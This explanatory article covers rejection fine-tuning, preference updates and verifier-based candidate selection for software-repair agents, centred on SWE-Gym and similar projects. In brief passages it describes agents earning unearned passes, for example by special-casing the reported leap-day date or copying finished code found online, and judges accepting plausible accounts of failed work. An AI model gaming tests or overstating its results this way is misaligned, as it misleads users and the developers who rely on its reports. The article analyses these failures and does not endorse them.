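# Rejection fine-tuning, preference updates and candidate selection for AI agents

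## What changes when the ranked object is a whole trajectory

A language-model agent uses a large language model to work on a task over many turns. The model writes a command, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next command. To get better results, developers often sample several attempts at the same task and rank them. They can use the ranking in three ways. Rejection fine-tuning discards the attempts that fail a check and trains the model to imitate the rest. A preference update trains the model on pairs of attempts to make the better attempt in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Candidate selection leaves the model unchanged and submits the highest-ranked attempt.

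All three methods became common for single answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems and replies in a chat. An agent's attempt may contain dozens of decisions and thousands of words the model didn't write. The useful result, such as a repaired program or a changed booking, may be a small part of the text or lie outside it. The methods still apply, but how well they work depends heavily on what checks the attempts and how much of each attempt the check covers.

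### One attempt at a bug report

Suppose a user reports that a software library's date parser rejects leap days. An agent receives the report and a copy of the code. It lists the files, opens the parser, runs a short script that reproduces the error, edits one function, reruns the script and submits a patch, which is a file listing the lines to add and remove.

The *trajectory* is the full, ordered record of the model's reasoning, its actions (the tool calls that open, edit and run things) and the environment's responses during this attempt. The *artifact* is what the attempt leaves behind, which a checker can judge without seeing the trajectory. Here it is the patch; elsewhere it may be a database state or a final answer. The *policy* is the language model that chooses the actions, and the *scaffold* is the program around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and turn structure. *Agentic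 Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025), a survey of 242 studies, divides these systems into model and scaffold in the same way. It reserves "agent" for systems in which the model picks each next step, as opposed to pipelines whose designers fix the stages beforehand.

A *verifier* is anything that accepts, scores or ranks an attempt. Its simplest output is an *outcome label*, a single verdict on the whole attempt, usually pass or fail.

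Real attempts tend to run longer than the leap-day repair. For *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on repair tasks. The successful ones averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

### Repository tasks and their tests

Most of the evidence on ranking agent attempts comes from tasks like the leap-day bug, because software projects come with tests. To make a repository task, benchmark builders take an issue from a real project, a snapshot of the code before the fix, and the tests from the developers' fix. They run the tests on the old code, then again with the developers' patch applied. Tests that fail at first and pass with the patch (*fail-to-pass tests*) capture the bug, while those that pass both times (*regression tests*)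 check that existing behavior still works. An agent's patch counts as correct only if all these tests pass. The agent cannot see these *hidden tests* while it works.

SWE-bench, the benchmark that established this pattern, has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories. Pan and colleagues count an average of about 132 tests per task, of which 9 are fail-to-pass. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human developers screened for clear descriptions and fair tests, though defects remain. The 20 to 40% success rates on this subset cited below are for open models of modest size and are a poor guide to frontier performance. Jiang and colleagues report that systems built on Claude Fable 5 resolve 80.3% of the issues in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor.

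Developers can use hidden tests to label as many training attempts as they sample, but these tests don't help a user with a new bug. As Jiang and colleagues point out, there may be no test that triggers the bug. Other kinds of verifier fill that gap, and each makes different kinds of errors.

| Kind of verifier | How it reaches a verdict | What it usually examines | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
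| Hidden tests | Runs tests that the project's developers wrote | Artifact | Passes a faulty patch that the tests do not cover |
| Generated tests | Runs tests that a model wrote for the issue | Artifact | Fails a correct patch because the test is wrong |
| Reference check | Compares a final state or answer with a stored correct one | Artifact | Passes a lucky guess |
| Trained verifier | A model fine-tuned on labelled attempts produces a score | Trajectory, artifact or both | Rewards surface features that went with success in training |
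| Judge | A language model with a prompt, and no training for the purpose, gives a verdict | Trajectory, artifact or both | Accepts a plausible account of work that failed |

Hidden and generated tests are *execution-based* verifiers because they run code against the artifact. Trained verifiers and judges are *execution-free* because they read and score the attempt without running tests. Any of the five can give an *unearned pass*, which is a passing verdict for an attempt that did not do the task as intended. For example, an agent may get one by editing the parser to recognise only the date in the bug report.

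### Rejection fine-tuning

The procedure has three steps. Developers sample several attempts per task, keep those that the verifier accepts, and fine-tune the model on what remains. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the general version with a trained reward model as the filter. For repository agents the filter is usually a test suite. If $\mathcal{D}^{+}$ is the set of accepted trajectories, the loss is

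$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}^{+}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N_\tau} m_i \, \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}).$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_{N_\tau}$ are all the tokens of trajectory $\tau$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the next token. The *loss mask* $m_i$ is 1 for tokens that the policy wrote and 0 for the task description and the environment's responses. The model still conditions on masked tokens but isn't trained to produce them.

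In the leap-day attempt, the masked part includes the parser's source code and the script's error message, which tools returned at the policy's request. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, treats a missing mask as a serious bug, because the model would then learn to produce a tool's output as though it were its own choice. The guide advises developers to build the mask segment by segment as the trajectory grows, and to have the code check that at least some policy tokens contribute to the loss.

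That warning is probably too strong for supervised training. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 terminal sessions, both with the standard mask, which excludes the environment's responses from the loss, and without it. Those responses made up about 45% of the tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the standard mask did as well or slightly better after fine-tuning alone, scoring 4.5% against 4.4% for the smaller model and 9.2% against 7.9% for the larger. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the smaller model scored higher without the mask (7.2% against 5.6%). Without the mask, the larger model solved fewer tasks on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but more with sixteen attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). With 89 tasks and standard errors above one point on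 the sixteen-attempt figures, these results are a reason to test the standard mask but are too uncertain to justify dropping it.

In reinforcement learning proper the mask has a firmer basis, which also explains what rejection fine-tuning does when the samples are *on-policy*, that is, when they come from the model in training. Let $R(\tau)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts a trajectory and 0 if it does not, and let $J(\theta)$ be the expected value of $R$, which is simply the acceptance rate. A trajectory alternates actions $a_t$ and responses $o_t$. With $h_t$ for everything that precedes action $t$, its probability is

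$$p_\theta(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $P$ the environment. The standard policy-gradient identity gives $\nabla J = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)]$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms vanish from the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. What remains is

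$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \Big].$$

We can estimate this gradient from $N$ sampled trajectories by adding up the inner sums over the accepted ones and dividing by $N$, since the rejected ones contribute zero. The estimate equals $-\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}/N$, so gradient descent on the masked loss is gradient ascent on the acceptance rate. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu et al., 2022) made this argument for models that train on their own successful reasoning, and it applies to agents too once the environment's terms have dropped out.

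Rejection fine-tuning is thus a policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1 and no baseline. Many reinforcement-learning methods subtract a baseline from the reward, usually the mean over attempts at the same task. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common choice, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight pass, GRPO gives each pass a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Rejection fine-tuning gives them weights of 1 and 0, so failures lose probability only because the accepted attempts gain it.

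This matters less than it seems for a single step on fresh samples, since a constant baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged and only reduces noise. It matters more over many steps on the same batch, because a model can lower the log-probability of a failure without limit but cannot raise the log-probability of a success above zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives this as the reason training on successes alone is stable. However, a task on which every attempt fails then contributes nothing to training, and Zelikman and colleagues found that their training loop stopped improving once the model solved no new problems.

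The equivalence is exact only for the first training step, because after that the model differs from the one that produced the samples. Developers also often train a small model on a stronger model's successes. That data is *off-policy*, so the equivalence doesn't hold even at the first step. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows that fine-tuning on filtered data still maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound follows from the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$, where $u$ is the ratio of a trajectory's probability under the new model to its probability under the sampling model. It is tight when the two models are identical and loosens as they diverge.

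It is unsettled how much rejection fine-tuning loses in practice by having no negative signal. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared methods on mathematics problems, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Plain rejection fine-tuning reached an average accuracy of 52.3%, and GRPO reached 56.3%. A variant of rejection fine-tuning that corrects for the drift between sampling and training reached 56.1%. Training on successes alone reduced the variety of the model's outputs faster than GRPO did, and GRPO overtook it late in training. *Agent Q* (2024), a study of web agents that sums the same loss over an agent's actions, rates rejection fine-tuning lower and uses it mostly as a baseline. Mathematics problems with a checkable final answer are a favorable case for outcome labels, so the small gap that Xiong and colleagues found may not hold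 for agents.

### Preference updates

A *preference pair* consists of two attempts at the same task, or two actions in the same state, with one marked better. The usual way to train on such pairs is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its building block is the log-ratio of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, which measures how much likelier the policy makes that answer than a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does:

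$$\rho_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the dispreferred one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the model before the update.

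The formula comes from an older two-stage procedure, in which developers fit a reward model to human preferences and then maximize its reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ that keeps the policy near the reference. Rafailov and colleagues take the known expression for the optimal policy in the second stage and rearrange it to write the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The standard statistical model of preferences uses only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. The result depends only on the policy and the reference, so developers don't need a separate reward model.

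The gradient raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight that grows the more wrongly the current model orders the pair. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the weight is one half. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to about 0.12 once the difference between the two log-ratios reaches 20. A trajectory can reach that difference sooner than a single answer, because its log-probability is a sum over thousands of tokens and small changes per token add up.

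Unlike rejection fine-tuning, DPO trains directly against the worse attempt. When pairs come from outcome labels, it can use only tasks with both passing and failing attempts. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even when the better attempt becomes less likely, as long as the worse one's log-probability falls more. If the verifier orders a pair wrongly, the update pushes both attempts in the wrong direction. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, where an answer is one uninterrupted piece of text. When environment responses interrupt the model's text, the loss has to take a multi-step form.

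### Candidate selection

Selection adds computation when the agent runs. The agent makes $k$ attempts, the verifier scores them, and the user receives only the one with the highest score. A common way to get a score from a language model is to ask whether the attempt succeeded and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next token. Because only the top-ranked attempt is used, mistakes in ordering the bottom half don't affect the result.

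*Pass@k* is the share of tasks for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. It is the ceiling for any selection method. *Best@k* is the share of tasks for which the attempt that the verifier picks is correct; some papers write RM@k. *Recovered headroom* relates the two:

$$\text{recovered headroom} = \frac{\text{best@}k - \text{pass@}1}{\text{pass@}k - \text{pass@}1}.$$

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at each of 100 tasks. A single attempt succeeds on 30 tasks on average, and 50 tasks have at least one successful attempt. If the verifier picks a successful attempt on 42 tasks, selection gains 12 tasks out of a possible 20, so recovered headroom is 60%. Random choice would give 0% on average, a perfect verifier would give 100%, and a verifier that systematically prefers failed attempts would give a negative figure.

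Researchers usually run more than $k$ attempts at each task and average over subsets of size $k$. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task pass, the estimate of pass@k for that task is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With one success in four attempts, half of all pairs contain the success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5.

Pan and colleagues' fine-tuned agent solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. Its pass@16 was 42.8% and their trained verifier's best@16 was 32.0%, so the verifier recovered 51% of the headroom between the single-attempt score and pass@16. At eight attempts, the figures were 37.8% and 29.8%, and the verifier recovered 53%. Going from eight to sixteen attempts solved more tasks, but the verifier still recovered only about half of the headroom. These shares are approximate because the single-attempt figure comes from a run without random sampling, while the later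 attempts used some.

### Where trajectories differ from single answers

An outcome label on a trajectory covers many decisions. In the leap-day attempt, one "pass" applies to the choice of file, the reproduction script, the edit and every exploratory command between them. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that when policy gradients use a single reward at the end, every token the policy generated gets the same credit. A useless detour in a successful run is therefore reinforced as much as the edit that fixed the bug.

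Successful runs can contain detours and harmful steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) used a prompted model to label each step of 10,000 software-repair attempts. The model marked 4.1% of the steps in passing attempts as harmful, and 7.1% in failing ones. The hand-labelled attempts had about 22 steps each, and at that length a 4.1% rate comes to nearly one harmful step per passing attempt. The 7.1% rate implies that over nine-tenths of the steps that rejection fine-tuning discards were harmless or useful. Neither rate is precise, since the model found only 28% of the steps that people had marked as harmful.

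Attempts also differ in length far more than answers to one question usually do. The passing trajectories of Pan and colleagues ran from about 2,600 to 81,000 tokens. The loss given above sums over tokens, so long attempts influence the model more than short ones unless developers average within each trajectory. Length is also related to success. In the same sample, a quarter of the failing attempts ended within nine messages and a tenth ran to a hundred or more, while half of the passing ones took between 25 and about 48 messages. A trained verifier could therefore score rather well by learning which lengths are typical of passing attempts and ignoring the patches.

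Long trajectories may not fit into the verifier's context, the amount of text a model can process at once. Pan and colleagues trained their verifier only on trajectories of up to 32,000 tokens. Their length statistics for attempts by GPT-4o and Claude suggest that a limit of this size would remove fewer than a tenth of the passing attempts and more than a tenth of the failing ones. A verifier trained with such a limit is therefore not trained on the longest failures, in which an agent wanders until it runs out of turns.

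Trajectories are harder to rank than single answers partly because the environment can behave differently between attempts. A search engine may return other pages next week, and a test that depends on timing can pass once and fail once on the same patch. Cheng and colleagues define the state of a tool-using agent as its interaction history together with the state of its sandbox, the isolated machine on which its code runs. The written trajectory contains only the history, so two attempts with identical text so far can diverge after the same command, and a verifier that reads the text cannot identify the cause. Slinko and colleagues found that two evaluation runs of the same model could differ by up to 4.8%. This figure does not separate the effect of the model's own sampling from that of changes in the environment. Repeated runs are therefore needed to tell whether a difference of a point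 or two between methods is real.

Finally, developers have to decide what input to give the verifier. For OpenHands, a scaffold that leaves each step to the model, Pan and colleagues gave their verifier the log of actions and responses. For MoatlessTools, which leads the model through a fixed workflow, they gave it the issue, the relevant code and the patch. A patch is short and is what the user will receive, but only the log shows whether the agent reproduced the bug or ran a test. The log also includes the agent's own claims that its fix works.

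## SWE-Gym: fine-tuning on the repository trajectories that pass the tests

SWE-Gym is a collection of software-repair tasks for training agents. Pan and colleagues released it in December 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Until then, researchers training open repository agents mostly had either real bug reports without a running copy of the software, or runnable exercises much smaller than a real project. SWE-Gym combined real reports with runnable projects, and the team also published their trajectories and models. Later open projects often use the same method, rejection fine-tuning of a smaller model on a stronger model's successes.

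The best SWE-Gym system solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and it needed a trained verifier and sixteen attempts per task. Newer models score higher. In September 2026, *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou et al., 2026) listed 91.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model less than a third the size of SWE-Gym's largest, was listed at 43.8% before Zhang, Ou and colleagues trained it. SWE-Gym is still worth studying because Pan and colleagues used one set of test verdicts in several ways, and some of those uses failed.

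### The tasks and the accepted trajectories

SWE-Gym has 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories, none of which appear in SWE-bench. Getting old versions of these projects to run took about 200 hours of manual work and 10,000 hours of processor time. The tasks are probably harder than SWE-bench's because the developers' fixes change about 70 lines on average, compared with 33 in SWE-bench.

Pan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these tasks in the OpenHands scaffold and kept every trajectory whose final patch passed the hidden tests. Of about 6,050 recorded attempts, 491 passed, or 8%. Pan and colleagues sampled GPT-4o far more often than Claude, so GPT-4o produced 424 of the passing trajectories and Claude produced 67. When each model had one attempt at the same 230 easier tasks, with the same limit on turns, Claude solved 67 and GPT-4o solved 19.

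The filter also changed the mix of tasks. The 491 accepted trajectories cover only 294 distinct tasks. The data-analysis library pandas supplies nearly a third of SWE-Gym's tasks but 14% of the accepted trajectories, while just over half of those trajectories come from two projects, moto and MONAI. Some of this shift comes from the extra sampling on the 230 easier tasks. The rest occurs because the filter keeps few trajectories from projects on which the teacher models usually fail.

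### What fine-tuning changed

Pan and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open family of coding models, on the 491 trajectories. The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified before and after training. An attempt counts as stuck if the agent repeats the same action three times in a row.

| Model size | Tasks solved | Attempts stuck in a loop | Attempts that edit no code |
|---|---|---|---|
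| 7 billion | 1.8% → 10.6% | 39.6% → 21.0% | 45.8% → 33.8% |
| 14 billion | 4.0% → 16.4% | 32.1% → 21.3% | 44.9% → 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 7.0% → 20.6% | 29.4% → 23.8% | 9.5% → 13.8% |

Much of the two smaller models' gain could come from better basic habits, such as using the editor properly and not repeating a command. This explains the largest model's gain less well. After training, it solved almost three times as many tasks, even though it left the code unchanged slightly more often. Among its attempts that edited the code, the share that solved the task rose from about 8% to 24%, so its repairs got better.

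Pan and colleagues also trained on a quarter and on half of the 491 trajectories. Scores rose with each increase, most clearly for the 32-billion-parameter model, with no sign of levelling off at the full set. Keeping only one trajectory per task made little difference when the total number of trajectories was the same. They concluded that sampling more trajectories from the existing tasks would improve scores with the fewest resources.

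### The failed self-improvement run

To collect more trajectories, Pan and colleagues used the newly fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model, which costs less to run than GPT-4o or Claude. It made six attempts at every SWE-Gym task, and 868 of these attempts, about 6%, passed the hidden tests. The team then trained the original base model on these 868 trajectories together with the 491 old ones.

The training set had almost tripled in size, but the score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks chosen to be easier and cheaper to run, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%, or from 46 solved tasks to 26. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the gap is about two and a half standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. However, this was a single training run.

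This result does not contradict the policy-gradient argument for rejection fine-tuning, because that argument holds only for on-policy samples and the entire training set was off-policy for the model being trained. Pan and colleagues call the 868 trajectories "on-policy" because the fine-tuned model produced them, but they trained the base model, which had produced none of the 1,359 trajectories.

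At least three causes are plausible, and no experiment in the paper separates them. One is that the training attempts came, on average, from a weaker model. Almost two-thirds of the new training set came from a model that solves about a fifth of SWE-bench Verified and gets stuck in a loop on about a quarter of it. An attempt can loop for several turns and still end in a correct patch, so a filter that checks only the patch keeps the loop as an example to imitate. Another possible cause is repetition, because a task that the model solves easily can enter the training set up to six times. Pan and colleagues suspect the algorithm or the base model. They suggest that two changes might help: a stronger base model, or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that also learns from failed attempts.

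A larger experiment shows that training a model on its own successes can improve it. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. They chose 7,249 tasks and ran each task's tests 50 times to exclude tasks with inconsistent results, which would have made the labels noisy. The model attempted every task ten times, and 6,548 attempts passed. Fine-tuning the model on these trajectories for one epoch raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 11.4% to 20.5%.

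The training also raised the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) from 31.0% to 43.0%, a larger gain than in its single-attempt score. Any loss of variety from training only on successes was therefore too small to stop the model from solving new tasks.

This run differed from the failed one in several ways that could matter. Golubev and colleagues trained the model on its own trajectories, as the policy-gradient argument assumes. They used more than seven times as many trajectories and went through them once, whereas Pan and colleagues allowed up to five passes. The starting model also had an obvious fault to correct, because it often wrote badly formatted commands. Golubev and colleagues call this its dominant problem, so they masked every turn that had caused a formatting error. Because masked text stays in the context, the model could still learn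 how to recover from such an error. Masking can also exclude steps that a model has judged to be wrong, as in step rejection fine-tuning. It is unclear how much of the gain came from better formatting and how much from better repairs.

Pan and colleagues also tried self-improvement in MoatlessTools, a scaffold that leads the model through fixed stages. Before fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 19.0% of SWE-bench Lite in MoatlessTools, against 3.0% in OpenHands, so it had far more successes to learn from. In each of two rounds, the model attempted 230 tasks 30 times each, and they fine-tuned it on the accepted trajectories. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 7.0% to 9.0% and then to 10.0%. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 19.7% after the first round and stayed there, a gain of two tasks out of 300.

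These small gains fit the view that self-improvement is safer when the scaffold allows fewer ways to go wrong, but they also suggest a limit. Over the two rounds, the share of attempts in which the 32-billion-parameter model edited nothing fell from 24.3% to 9.7%. It submitted many more patches, but almost none of the additional ones were correct. Pan and colleagues attribute the limited gain to the restricted set of actions and to rejection fine-tuning itself. The lighter form of training this model received, compared with the smaller one, may also have contributed.

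### Easy tasks and the cap of two

Sampling many attempts per task gives easy tasks a large weight in the training data. Suppose an agent makes 30 attempts at each of two tasks and succeeds with probability 0.8 on the first and 0.05 on the second. The expected numbers of accepted trajectories are $30 \times 0.8 = 24$ and $30 \times 0.05 = 1.5$, so the easy task contributes 16 times as many training examples on average, though the model has much less to learn from it.

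Pan and colleagues limited this effect with a cap of two accepted trajectories per task. The easy task then contributes 2, since fewer than two successes in 30 attempts is practically impossible. For the hard task, let $S$ be the number of successes. The probability of exactly one success is about 0.34 and the probability of two or more is about 0.45, so the expected contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(S, 2)] = P(S = 1) + 2\,P(S \ge 2) \approx 0.34 + 0.89 \approx 1.2.$$

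The cap lowers the ratio of easy-task to hard-task trajectories from sixteen to about 1.6. There is still a 21% chance that all 30 attempts at the hard task fail, which would leave no trajectories from that task to train on.

The real sample was even more lopsided. In the first MoatlessTools round, the 7-billion-parameter model produced 172 accepted trajectories. A cap of one per task would leave 36 of them, a cap of two 62, and a cap of three 82, so the model solved 36 of the 230 tasks at least once, 26 at least twice and 20 at least three times. Those 20 tasks, fewer than a tenth of the total, supplied 150 of the 172 trajectories and would have made up 87% of the training data without a cap.

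The effect on performance was much smaller than the imbalance suggests. On SWE-bench Lite, the model solved 27 of 300 tasks (9.0%) with a cap of one, 29 (9.7%) with a cap of two, 23 (7.7%) with a cap of three and 28 (9.3%) without a cap. These differences are well within the noise, so they don't show that a cap of two gives a better model. Training on 62 trajectories worked about as well as training on 172, and it takes less compute.

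When a task had more successes than the cap allowed, Pan and colleagues kept those with the fewest model responses. This removes some detours, but it could also remove good practice, such as running the tests after an edit before submitting, because the extra step adds responses.

### The trained verifier

Pan and colleagues used the test verdicts a second time to train a verifier for candidate selection. They fine-tuned the same 32-billion Qwen model to read a whole OpenHands trajectory and to answer YES if the attempt had passed the hidden tests and NO if it had failed. If $l_y$ and $l_n$ are the log-probabilities that the verifier gives to YES and NO as its next token, the score is

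$$r = \frac{\exp(l_y)}{\exp(l_y) + \exp(l_n)}.$$

The division excludes any probability the model gives to other tokens. If YES has probability 0.6 and NO has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

The verifier's training set contained 1,318 passing and 1,318 failing trajectories. Failures were far more common in the original samples, so Pan and colleagues discarded most of them to balance the set. Training on equal numbers of successes and failures inflates the verifier's scores, because the agent it ranks solves only about a fifth of the tasks. If the verifier is perfectly calibrated on balanced data, a score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by the agent's actual odds of success, about 1 to 4, gives even odds, or a 50% chance. This correction never changes the order of two scores, so a developer can ignore it when picking the best attempt but would need it to accept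 every attempt above a fixed score.

The source of the verifier's training trajectories made a large difference. Of the 1,318 successes, 443 came from GPT-4o and Claude and 875 from the fine-tuned agent whose attempts the verifier would later rank. Pan and colleagues compared this mixture with each source alone, using the verifier to choose among eight attempts. With the mixture, best@8 was about 27%. With only the trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude, it levelled off at around 22%, barely above the agent's single-attempt score of 20.6%. Trajectories from the agent alone gave a result in between. This is probably because the agent fails in ways that the stronger models rarely do, so a verifier trained only on their failures can't detect the agent's mistakes. For the same reason, the verifier may not rank attempts by later agents well.

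In that comparison, training updated all of the verifier's weights. Switching to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only a small set of added weights, raised best@8 from 27.2% to 29.8%. Pan and colleagues suggest that training fewer weights may have reduced overfitting, which is plausible with only 2,636 examples.

The LoRA verifier reaches a best@16 of 32.0%, against a pass@16 of 42.8%. On 54 of the 500 tasks, the agent produced a correct patch but the verifier chose a wrong one, so the user receives a broken patch.

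Selection also helped where further fine-tuning had added little. In MoatlessTools, Pan and colleagues trained a verifier on attempts from the second round of self-improvement, capped at two successes per task and balanced with failures. Using it to choose among eight attempts raised the 32-billion model's score on SWE-bench Lite from 19.7% to 26.3%, a gain of 6.6 points, whereas two rounds of fine-tuning on the model's own successes had added 0.7. The comparison isn't quite fair, because selection requires eight attempts for every new task, while fine-tuning is done only once. Still, the test results contained information that rejection fine-tuning hadn't used, perhaps because it discards the failed attempts, which the verifier was trained on.

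### Larger versions of the recipe

The main effort in building SWE-Gym was manually getting old code to run. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this work by starting from a recent, working version of each project and introducing bugs. They had language models rewrite functions or undo past changes, and used a program to make small random edits, such as removing a condition. They kept a bug only if it broke at least one existing test, then had a language model write a matching bug report. This produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories, using roughly 20 hours of human labor and $1,360.

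Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of these tasks, and 36% passed. Capping the passing trajectories at three per task left 5,016. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model trained on them solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, about twice SWE-Gym's score. The larger training set could account for most of that difference but not all of it, because Yang and colleagues' model reached 28.2% with only 500 trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The remaining lead may be because Yang and colleagues used a different scaffold, SWE-agent, and gave four-fifths of the tasks to Claude, whereas GPT-4o had produced most of SWE-Gym's accepted trajectories.

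Yang and colleagues justify their cap by saying that tasks the teacher solves repeatedly make the trained model worse. They found no clear relation between the difficulty of tasks and their value as training data. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on four sets of 500 successful trajectories, in order of increasing difficulty, and the models solved 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Variety had a clearer effect, since performance rose as the number of repositories increased from 4 to 100 with the number of trajectories fixed at 700. If a cap helps, it is probably because it leaves room for different tasks, and the difficulty of those tasks seems to matter less.

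A weakness of the method is that the teacher can run the tests that decide whether its attempt counts, because SWE-smith makes existing tests fail and leaves them in the repository. A related experiment shows how this could affect what the student learns. When Yang and colleagues put a failing test into the bug report, the teacher solved more tasks but often skipped writing a script to reproduce the bug. A model trained on those trajectories tried to reproduce the bug in 127 of 500 attempts, against 379 for a model trained with ordinary reports. Its score was only slightly lower, 7.3% against 7.7%, so skipping reproduction may matter less for the benchmark than for a user whose bug has no test.

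Looping also persisted at this scale. More than a quarter of the 32-billion-parameter model's trajectories contained a run of at least ten commands of the same kind, compared with under 4% for its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Trajectories with a run that long failed 89% of the time. The model had learned from 5,016 of the teacher's successful trajectories. Its looping is a plausible consequence of training without failures, because nothing in the loss directly penalizes a repeated command.

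In *Marathoner*, Zhang and colleagues applied the recipe to much longer tasks. Each task starts from a pull request, a proposed change to a project, that added at least 100 lines of new code. Half of the task pool comes from changes of more than 1,000 lines. They used 50,000 such tasks and made another 3,000 by combining five tasks into each, which counted as solved only if the tests for all five passed. The teacher, Kimi K3, worked on every task in three scaffolds so that the student would not learn patterns specific to one.

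| Scaffold | Accepted trajectories | Share of 53,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14,159 | 26.7% |
| Codex | 13,583 | 25.6% |
| OpenClaw | 13,078 | 24.7% |

Each task is attempted once in each scaffold, so it can contribute at most three trajectories, which has the same effect as Yang and colleagues' cap. The joined tasks probably contributed very few. If each of the five parts succeeded independently a quarter of the time, all five would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the true rate could be higher. But filtering on a single pass-or-fail verdict becomes wasteful as tasks grow longer, because it discards an attempt that completes four of the five parts along with one that completes none.

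Fine-tuning on the 40,820 accepted trajectories raised Qwen3.5-9B from 43.8% to 58.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 27.3% to 49.7% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. There is some reason to doubt the quality of the accepted set, because the tasks come from public repositories and Zhang and colleagues gave the agents internet access. An agent could in principle have passed the tests by finding the finished code online and copying it. Training on such trajectories would teach the student to search for solutions instead of writing them.

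Rejection fine-tuning was the main training method in SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, but it has since been used to prepare models for reinforcement learning. Golubev and colleagues followed it with a variant of GRPO, which raised their score from 20.5% to 39.0%. In *Marathoner*, GRPO raised the score from 58.4% to 77.5%. In both projects, the second stage added more than the first. The first stage isn't therefore unnecessary, because reinforcement learning requires a model that succeeds at least occasionally, and neither result shows how much reinforcement learning would have improved the untrained model.

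### When the outcome is a number

Many tasks have no natural pass mark. When an agent improves a machine-learning program, developers have to decide how accurate the resulting model must be for the trajectory to be worth imitating. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) generated 555 such tasks, each with starter code that sets a baseline score. GPT-5 attempted each task up to 256 times, and filtering reduced about 34,000 trajectories to 17,000.

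They compared two rules. The baseline rule keeps every attempt that beats the starter code. The other rule compares attempts at the same task with each other. If attempt $k$ at task $i$ scores $s_i^{(k)}$, and the scores for that task have mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, its z-score is

$$z_i^{(k)} = \frac{s_i^{(k)} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

and the rule discards attempts below a chosen threshold. Scores with different units, such as accuracy and game points, thereby become comparable.

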